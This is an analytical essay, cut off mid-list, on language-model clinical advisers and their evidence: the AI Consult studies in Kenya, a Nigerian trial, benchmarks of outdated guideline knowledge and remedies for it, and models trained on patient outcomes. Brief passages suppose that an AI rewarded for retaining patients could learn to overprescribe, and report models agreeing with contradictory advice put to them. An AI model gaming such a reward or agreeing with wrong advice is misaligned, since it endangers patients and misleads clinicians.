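Unlike Watson for Oncology, AI Consult, a language-model adviser used in Kenya, has been tested in a randomised trial, with nearly 10,000 patients. Its owner, Penda Health, runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi that see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and often has no specialist to ask.

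Penda had already tried software based on written rules. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that decision trees for common conditions, along with other efforts to improve quality, raised adherence to guidelines at Penda from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Clinicians still made many mistakes in questioning patients, diagnosing them and planning their care, partly because the trees covered only some conditions. Penda turned to a language model because it could handle any kind of case.

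### How AI Consult works

AI Consult reads what the clinician types into the patient's record: vital signs, the main complaint, notes on the history and examination, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions. Each time the clinician finishes one of these sections, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

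A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open or ignore the alert. A red pop-up means a safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may keep the original plan. In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea whose stool test showed no parasites. The clinician removed the drug after getting a red alert that it wasn't indicated.

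Penda adapted the model by writing a long prompt rather than retraining it on Kenyan data. The prompt describes local diseases and the clinics' resources, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of each colour. Penda's staff adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. Early versions raised red alerts for so many details missing from patients' histories that clinicians couldn't have dealt with them all, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Some clinicians still wanted the tool to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, for example on meningitis and heart attacks.

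### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

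| Part of the visit | Fall in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

The last row implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

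These results come from March and April. Because clinicians often left red alerts unresolved in the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then began tracking the share of visits that ended with an alert still red, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. That share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

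Penda had in effect made agreement with the software a target, and the physicians' ratings suggest that the target had some value. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, compared with 34% where it was green. A red alert was therefore a useful warning, but errors were still common enough in visits with green alerts that a green alert was only weak reassurance.

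The rating instructions defined good treatment partly as "guideline-concordant", so the score partly measured agreement with guidelines. Two physicians who read the same record often disagreed on whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). Such disagreement is more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one.

A more serious problem is that the tool changed the notes as well as the care. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per note and the others about 490. A physician reading a record can't tell whether a clinician never asked a question or asked it but didn't write down the answer.

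When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the records, their ratings showed larger falls in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. The researchers suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had been revising their notes to meet one language model's criteria, and another language model then graded those notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

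Penda called patients eight days after their visit, and just under 40% answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among patients whose drugs the physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Some patients probably wanted a drug they didn't need and were satisfied when they got it. An AI rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could therefore learn to overprescribe.

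### How advice can match guidelines and still be harmful

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice given by an earlier version of AI Consult, which Penda's clinicians used from July to September 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, the system had no coloured alerts, and the developers hadn't supplied the model with Kenyan guidelines. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records, using the health ministry's guidelines and their own judgement.

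The researchers found that 1,455 of the responses (99%) aligned with local guidelines and that 115 (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations. Only 14 responses did not align, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones must have been counted as aligned.

Part of the explanation is that "aligned" combined the answers "yes" and "mostly". Each response was several paragraphs long, so it could mostly follow a guideline and still recommend one wrong drug. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem, in 54 of the harmful responses.

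The two questions also measured different things. A treatment guideline usually assumes that the clinician has the right diagnosis, and in 37 of the harmful responses the model failed to mention a critical alternative diagnosis. If a child with pneumonia is misdiagnosed with a cold, advice to rest and drink fluids matches the guideline for colds but could be dangerous.

The 7.8% figure is uncertain. Reviewers rated 78 of the harmful responses as minor concerns and 37 as major, and one reviewer gave 10 of the major ratings. A single doctor read most of the records. A later audit found that many of the major cases were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken test or drug that the clinician had already chosen. The clinic's follow-up found no patient injured by the advice. Even so, a developer scoring these responses only for guideline alignment would have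 recorded 99% and missed nearly all the ones that worried the doctors.

Clinicians at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Reviewers also found safety problems in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and changes prompted by the tool removed or reduced the risk in 118 of these (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a clinician could "adopt" a mistaken endorsement by doing nothing but had to change the plan to benefit from a correction.

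### The randomised trial

The trial tested the newer version, with the coloured alerts, between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed data from 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

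Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Ratings of the diagnosis and of the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and the physicians, who did not know which group each patient was in, decided which events counted. Failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital transfers, and deaths. They also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so even this measure depended partly on expert opinion about the care.

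| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct decision on antibiotics, patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
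| New diagnosis of high blood pressure, adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The last two rows are surprising, since better treatment plans should include better decisions about antibiotics and blood pressure. The antibiotic comparison covers few patients and could have missed a moderate improvement. But the higher ratings may also partly reflect fuller notes, as they may have in the earlier study.

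Clinicians also did not act on much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of the cases.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

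The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (2.2% against 2.0%), but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why adjustment changed the direction of the result. The most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were sicker, the AI group would have more failures even if the tool helped.

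An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | With AI | Failures | Without AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 2,500 | 75 (3.0%) | 1,500 | 60 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1,500 | 12 (0.8%) | 2,500 | 25 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 87 (2.2%) | 4,000 | 85 (2.1%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

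The trial's adjusted analysis deals with the problem by allowing for differences between clinics. It also allows for differences between clinicians, which limits the influence of a few busy clinicians with many failures. The investigators had reason to treat it as their main result. They estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but their interval runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. NPR's report, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026), describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. A reader could easily think that fewer patients in the AI group had a failure, when slightly more did.

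### What a rare, 14-day outcome can miss

Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Its designers planned for a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The 13% reduction in treatment errors in the 2025 study is a rough guide to the likely effect. Even if every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, a reduction of that size would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.75%.

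Detecting that change with 80% power would take about 139,000 patients, given the trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Bilal Mateen, an investigator on the trial, gave NPR the same figure for the number of patients needed to detect a meaningful difference. The two Kenyan studies are therefore compatible, because AI Consult may have reduced errors by as much as the physicians thought without changing outcomes enough for this trial to detect.

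Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Untreated high blood pressure or diabetes can damage the body over years without bringing the patient back to the clinic within 14 days. Many common infections also clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

Michigan Public describes a case that shows how the trial could count a missed heart defect as a success. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial might have recorded no failure on its main outcome.

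The trial left out people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom a mistake could do the most damage quickly. Penda's regular audits and feedback may also have left less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a newer one might give better advice. A clinic considering the tool can reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to reduce short-term failures by much, but not yet that it benefits patients or causes no rare, serious harm.

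### The Nigerian study

Jason Abaluck, one of the economists behind the studies of warfarin, worked with a Nigerian clinic network to compare different ways of judging AI advice on the same patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, enrolled 660 patients at two clinics in Kano between January and May 2025. Each patient went through the same steps:

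1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma questioned and examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic, who hadn't seen either plan, examined and treated the patient.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.
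5. The physician rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one the worker had revised with AI.

After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and for 95% they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Revised plans were 2.5 points less likely to leave out a needed drug but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. In about half of the cases, the physicians thought the two plans would do equal harm, and in the rest they favoured the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

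Three academic doctors from Kano then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, with two doctors rating each case. The researchers chose these patients because the clinic physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The table compares the clinic physician's ratings with the academic doctors' ratings for these 59 patients.

| | Academic doctors | Physicians at the clinic |
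|---|---|---|
| What they had | The health worker's notes, the physician's notes and all test results | The same notes and results, plus their own examination of the patient |
| Change in plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Change in plans that risked lasting harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| How much more often they judged the revised plan less harmful | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

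The three results are statistically significant for the academic doctors but not for the clinic physicians. With only 59 patients, the physicians' figures are imprecise, so chance may explain part of the gap. But the physicians' ratings of all the patients in the main analysis also showed almost no gain.

Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academic doctors gave this more credit than the clinic physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have been more aware of the long-term danger. The clinic physicians had talked to the patients and may have thought that the extra treatment wouldn't help with the patient's complaint, or that the patient wouldn't keep taking the drugs. The study can't show who was right, because every patient received the physician's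 treatment and there were no outcomes to measure for the health workers' plans.

Although the physicians examined the patient, they rated how far a plan fell short of their own, so their ratings partly measured agreement with an expert. They could also guess better than chance which plan the health worker had revised with AI, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

The laboratory tests were more objective but covered only three conditions. Malaria was rare because the study took place in the dry season. After the model's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker dropped the test and kept the malaria drug.

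Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one (4%) was positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested everyone with broadly relevant symptoms. Of 15 added tests for urinary infection, one was positive. The tests cost about 50 cents each, so finding even a few more cases might justify them, but the model had not picked out the patients most likely to be ill. The feedback also did not significantly improve the match between treatments and test results.

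The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer, so their review gave little protection against the weaker suggestions.

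To test whether the model lacked information, the researchers also replaced the health workers' description of each patient with the physician's and generated the advice again. The model's recommendations on tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but it still suggested more than one change per patient that led away from them. Some of those suggestions may have been right, since the physicians hadn't ordered a blood test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

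## Whether language models keep up when guidance changes

GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, was trained on text up to October 2023, and Penda's clinicians were still using it in 2025. If a guideline changed in between, the model's advice could reflect the change only if Penda described it in the prompt. Every language model has a training cut-off, but a model may also give superseded advice for other reasons.

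### Why old advice persists

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested models on the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. These reviews bring together the studies on a medical question, and Cochrane often updates them when new evidence arrives. The models' average scores were lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any earlier year. Their training text ran into 2023, so the training cut-off does not fully explain the lower scores.

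Old text also tends to outnumber new text. OLMo 2 is one of the few models whose developers publish the training text, so Vladika and colleagues could search it for the title of every review in their test. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. News stories, websites and later papers have had years to repeat the findings of a 2005 review, and they stay online after a new edition contradicts those findings.

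*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with guidelines. Models were gradually less accurate on more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cut-off. Both results fit the idea that models learn best what they read most often, but recent questions might also be harder. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by training the same model on different mixtures of old and new text.

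Searching for current guidance doesn't always solve the problem, because the retrieved text may conflict with what the model learned in training, and the model may follow either. Retrieved documents can also conflict with one another. In one of Guan's examples, a search agent found the correct Spanish guideline on a gut tumour, along with other web documents, and still chose the wrong answer.

### Cochrane verdicts that changed

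Vladika and colleagues built two tests from the Cochrane reviews. For the first, MedRevQA, they used a language model to turn 16,501 review abstracts into questions, each with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once and changed its verdict on 512. Those 512 make up the second test, MedChangeQA, and two annotators checked all of its verdicts by hand.

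Eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, answered the 512 questions from memory. Each gave the outdated verdict on between 32.0% and 40.6% of the questions. Six of the eight scored higher against the outdated verdicts than against the latest ones.

This is weaker evidence of outdated memory than it looks, because a model that guessed at random among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The comparison of old and new scores also depends on how often a model answers "supported". That answer is correct for 43% of the questions under the latest verdicts but only 30% under the outdated ones, so a model that always gave it would score higher on the latest verdicts without having learned anything from the reviews.

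The models' explanations are more telling, because some of them cited the old reviews. One such answer concerned necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies, and whether probiotics prevent it:

1. In 2014 a Cochrane review concluded that probiotics prevent severe cases and deaths, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice".
2. This remained Cochrane's published conclusion until 2020, and other writers could cite it as current.
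3. The 2020 and 2023 editions of the review both described the evidence as being of low to moderate certainty and called for more large trials.
4. Mistral 24B, a model released in January 2025, answered that the research supported probiotics and cited "a Cochrane review from 2014".

The 2023 review didn't conclude that probiotics fail, so the model was mainly wrong about how certain the evidence was. A doctor who relied on its answer might think the question was settled and see no need for another trial. The label is also debatable, because Vladika and colleagues told the model that assigned the verdicts to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when certainty was low. Under that rule, another annotator might have left this verdict as "supported".

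### The same patient under two editions

A 45-year-old Korean woman has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. She isn't obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25. She has "clinical obesity" under its 2024 guideline, because her waist measurement helps to confirm excess fat and she has other qualifying conditions.

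This is one of the 721 multiple-choice questions in TempoMed-Bench, which Guan and colleagues built from real changes between guideline editions. Each question names a guideline and its year. One option matches the newer edition, one matches the older, two match neither, and the last is "I don't know". The table shows four of the 14 models. The remaining answers were wrong in other ways or unusable.

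| Model | Newer edition | Older edition | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% |

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question so that the older edition became correct. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for the newer edition. It should have risen if old text simply outweighed new text.

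Guan and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that training makes models forget older guidance. The design of the questions may also contribute. In a published sample question about radiotherapy safety checklists, the option from the newer guideline is the longest and most thorough, while one of the wrong options removes human checks. A model could choose the newer option because it looks best, without having learned either edition.

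The models were also poor at identifying when guidance changed. Guan and colleagues took one statement from each edition of a guideline and asked whether it agreed with the latest guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and most of its answers followed no coherent pattern over the years. This matters to anyone using a model to judge whether a treatment was reasonable when it was given.

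### Rejecting bad advice

A clinician may also ask a model to confirm advice that is no longer correct. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested this with DriftMedQA, later renamed ConflictMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory version of each, for example by changing a blood-sugar threshold or replacing one drug with another. They put both versions into 11 kinds of patient story, some with a distraction such as the patient's own diagnosis. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the resulting 4,290 scenarios.

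GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the contradictory advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. GPT-4o's average of the two rates, 65%, was the highest of the seven models, while a model that endorsed everything would average 50%. Ministral-8B had the highest rejection rate, 80%, but given its average, it can't have endorsed more than about 40% of the current advice.

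Wu and colleagues invented the contradictory versions they call "outdated" rather than taking them from past guidelines. A model that endorsed one was probably agreeing with what it had just read, not remembering an old text. Such agreement is still dangerous if a doctor describes an obsolete plan and asks whether it is right, but updating the model's knowledge may not prevent it.

### Recognising a change without fully applying it

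In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested whether models could update recommendations without having to remember or search for the new guidance. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, has 1,709 revisions from 308 guideline updates. The model receives the old recommendation and the supporting passage from the new guideline, both dated, and has to write the updated recommendation.

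GPT-5 then graded each answer on three points: whether it reflected the direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the new advice, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change. The table's last column gives the difference between the first and third results for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied | Gap in points |
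|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% | 37.4 |

Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a gap of 20.1 points. Larger models in the same family generally scored higher, but their gaps weren't significantly smaller. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, had one of the larger gaps.

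Some gap is inevitable, because any answer that includes every part of a change also reflects its direction. The models were also told to answer concisely, and they were less likely to apply a revision fully when the new recommendation was long. Many of the failures were therefore omissions. Qwen3-4B didn't fully apply the revision in 41.5% of its answers, but it kept clinically meaningful outdated advice in only 5.9%. It kept such advice most often when a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%).

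Omissions can still be serious, for instance if the model leaves out which patients should not have the treatment. Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 didn't fully apply the revision. They judged 61 of these clinically incorrect and the other 83 acceptable. Clinical correctness is probably the more useful figure for a developer. GPT-5 graded GPT-5.6 Sol as clinically wrong about one revision in 12, even though Sol had been given the new evidence.

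### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tried giving models newer documents, telling them to put the new evidence first, and training them further. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts. The rows come from different tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the top PubMed result | GPT-4o | Latest Cochrane verdicts (F1) | 31.1 | 39.8 |
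| Search with ToolUniverse | GPT-5 | Newer guideline edition | 79.7% | 85.3% |
| Search with Biomni | GPT-5 | Newer guideline edition | 79.7% | 76.6% |
| Prompt that puts new evidence first | Qwen3-4B | Clinically correct revisions | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Further training on current guidance | Qwen3-4B | Cancer staging | 57.6% | 64.8% |

Retrieval usually helps, but less than one might expect. Google's benchmark from BMJ Best Practice includes 630 cases on advice that the editors had recently changed. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that web search raised Gemini models' adherence by 4.6 percentage points on these cases, where the models' knowledge was likely to be out of date, and by an average of 0.8 points on the main benchmark. Adherence was still far below the level reached when the researchers gave the models the right guidance, so much of the remaining problem is finding it. On the main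 benchmark, models also did better with a condensed extract than with the whole entry.

Retrieval can make a model less consistent. Wu and colleagues gave models a library containing only the 195 current recommendations, and the search found the right one 92% of the time. Yet Llama-3-8B endorsed both of two contradictory recommendations 70% of the time, up from 45% without retrieval. The retrieved text often differed from the false version of the recommendation only in a detail such as a threshold, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the similarity as support.

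Prompting is the easiest remedy, but it does little. When Zeng and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of the old recommendation, the share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that fully applied the revision rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

In one cancer study, further training improved a model's accuracy more than retrieval did. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, found current American recommendations that Qwen3-4B rejected and turned them into training questions. The best format described several similar patients and offered one shared list of answers, so the model had to learn what distinguished the patients. Training in this format raised accuracy on 1,992 cancer-staging cases by 7.2 points, while two retrieval methods raised it by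 2.0 and 2.4 points.

Huang and colleagues also used HealthBench Professional to check whether each remedy damaged the model's other abilities. The original model scored 0.247 and the retrained one 0.263. With retrieval, the score fell to 0.177 or 0.195, depending on the method. Two forms of knowledge editing, which aim to change particular facts inside a model, lowered it to 0.099 and 0.087. The tested model was small, and a stronger one may handle retrieved text better. Claude Opus 4.6, with no extra training, scored 67.3% on the staging cases, higher than the retrained Qwen model.

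Combining training with retrieval may work best. Wu and colleagues trained small models to prefer the current version of each recommendation and then added retrieval. Llama-3-8B endorsed both versions 26% of the time, compared with 43% after training alone. But the training continued until the models got all 195 pairs right, and the test scenarios used the same pairs, so the experiment shows how well models apply updates they have memorised. A developer would also have to repeat the training after every revision, whereas retrieval only requires replacing the document.

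### When the newest guideline is the answer key

TempoMed-Bench, ChronoEvo and Google's updated cases all treat the latest advice as correct. They measure how far a model lags behind current guidelines, but not whether the changes to those guidelines were right.

In 2008, a test built like ChronoEvo could have included the change from ordinary to tight glucose control in intensive care. A model would have earned full marks for recommending tight control, and the grader would have marked the looser target as outdated. A year later, the NICE-SUGAR trial found that the looser target was safer. Wu and colleagues cite that trial as a reason models must unlearn old standards, but their training method, applied in 2008, would have taught a model to reject the looser target.

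Delay is often harmful too. A model that missed the new evidence on SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure would have failed to recommend drugs that keep patients out of hospital. The tests can't distinguish this case from tight glucose control, because the answer key in both is the latest guideline. The Cochrane questions are a partial exception, since their answers come from reviews of the studies and can include a finding of insufficient evidence.

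An answer key also becomes outdated unless somebody updates it. Huang and colleagues checked an older benchmark, MedGUIDE, against the latest American cancer guidelines. They found that 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still matched, but only 43.8% of the questions on one common type of lung cancer did. After Qwen3-4B was retrained on current guidance, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver questions and fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung questions.

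Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same lung questions. Since only 43.8% of the answers in the key were still current, it must have matched an outdated answer on at least 41% of the questions. A developer who chose a model by this score could therefore end up preferring outdated answers. The score doesn't prove that Gemini would give old advice to a patient, because the current answer may not have been among the options.

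### Spotting weak advice before a trial overturns it

It would be more useful for models to recognise that a recommendation is poorly supported while it is still in force. The full MedRevQA test gives an early indication of whether they can, because it measures how well they match Cochrane's judgement of the evidence. Averaged over the three verdicts, the eight models identified between 38% and 46% of cases correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. They answered from memory and date from 2023 to early 2025, so current models given the studies may do much better.

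*HealthContradict* (Zhang, 2026) gave language models documents that were correct, incorrect or contradictory. Models with extra biomedical training could use the correct documents and resist the incorrect ones. A guideline can be harder to judge, because it may report its evidence accurately and still give advice that goes beyond that evidence. The 2008 advice on glucose, for example, cited a real trial but extended its result from one surgical unit to critically ill patients in general.

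None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict the result of a trial. A fair test would need trials that report after the model's training cut-off, since any recent model's training data probably covers NICE-SUGAR. Researchers would give the model the earlier studies behind each established practice, ask it which practices will fail, and wait for the results.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score the predictions. In the audit of three general medical journals, 24% of tests of established practice ended in reversal, so a model that always predicted success would be right 76% of the time. The researchers should instead check what share of the practices the model flags go on to fail. If it flagged 20 out of 100 and 12 of those failed, 60% of its flags would be correct, compared with 24% for practices picked at random. Trial funders could then use its list to decide what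 to test first.

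## Systems trained on patient outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train medical AI more on longitudinal records, such as hospital records and insurance claims, which follow patients over time. One such dataset, CRITICAL, covers about 400,000 intensive care patients before, during and after their stay. Developers would then test what a model had learned by asking it to predict the results of completed randomised trials, a step central to the proposal. Clinicians would still judge qualities such as empathy. Kaul and Khurshid hope that AI will eventually help to write guidelines instead of only citing them.

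It makes sense to train a model on patient records and check it against trials, because records are plentiful and trials are more trustworthy. But the check works only for questions that have been tested in a trial, and Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that the trial's result may already be in the model's training data.

Kaul and Khurshid reply to six objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
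| Training on patients' records violates their privacy | Developers already train on sensitive notes and scans, and can learn treatment effects from groups while protecting individuals |
| Developers have better tools for preparing text than records | True, and medical records need a similar investment |
| Most of the available medical data is text | The shift can be gradual and take years |
| Randomised trials have flaws too | A model can learn how a trial's design biases its result, and individual patients' data can help show who benefits |
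| Any usable system has to follow guidelines and consensus | Medical evidence is full of controversy, which AI should help to resolve instead of spreading |
| AI's main successes so far are in diagnosis and other intermediate tasks | Developers should keep working on these tasks and estimate how much they help patients |

The second and third replies are concessions that the data isn't ready. The fifth doesn't help a hospital that must defend its decisions today. Confounding by indication, the most serious difficulty with learning about treatments from records, is also missing from the list.

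### What a change of label can do

An outcome can be a better label than an expert's opinion even when the AI isn't choosing a treatment. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In 2021 an American team trained a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 people, with each person's reported pain as the label instead of the radiologist's grade, and tested it on 1,295 others.

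Black patients in the study reported much more pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a standard knee score. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, and differences in the network's scores accounted for 43%. Some of the extra pain therefore came from something visible in the knee that the usual grade doesn't capture. If developers had trained the network to agree with radiologists, it would have learned to overlook this too.

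The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The researchers estimated that replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. Pain matters to patients, but predicting it doesn't show which treatment reduces it, so the study couldn't show whether surgery would relieve the pain in those knees.

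In a 2022 paper, two members of that team, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, used what later happened to patients to judge emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for heart attacks. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and compared its predictions with those decisions. The doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who gained little from it. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. A model trained to copy the doctors would have learned both kinds of mistake.

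The study also had no test results for patients who weren't tested. Later heart attacks and deaths supplied some of the missing outcomes, but a doctor may have skipped the test because a patient was too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared shifts on which staff happened to test more or fewer patients. Patients don't choose their shift, so this comparison is closer to a randomised trial, and it supported the same conclusion.

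### The AI Clinician

Learning which treatment to give is harder, because records show only what happened after the treatment a patient received. Sepsis, an infection that leads to organ failure, is a common test case. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses repeatedly. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for better doses.

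Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, which would have endangered patients. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, learned from old records instead:

1. The researchers took 17,083 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital and divided them into four-hour blocks. They used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory values, to assign each block to one of 750 patient states.
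2. They sorted doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and ignored moves that they saw fewer than five times.
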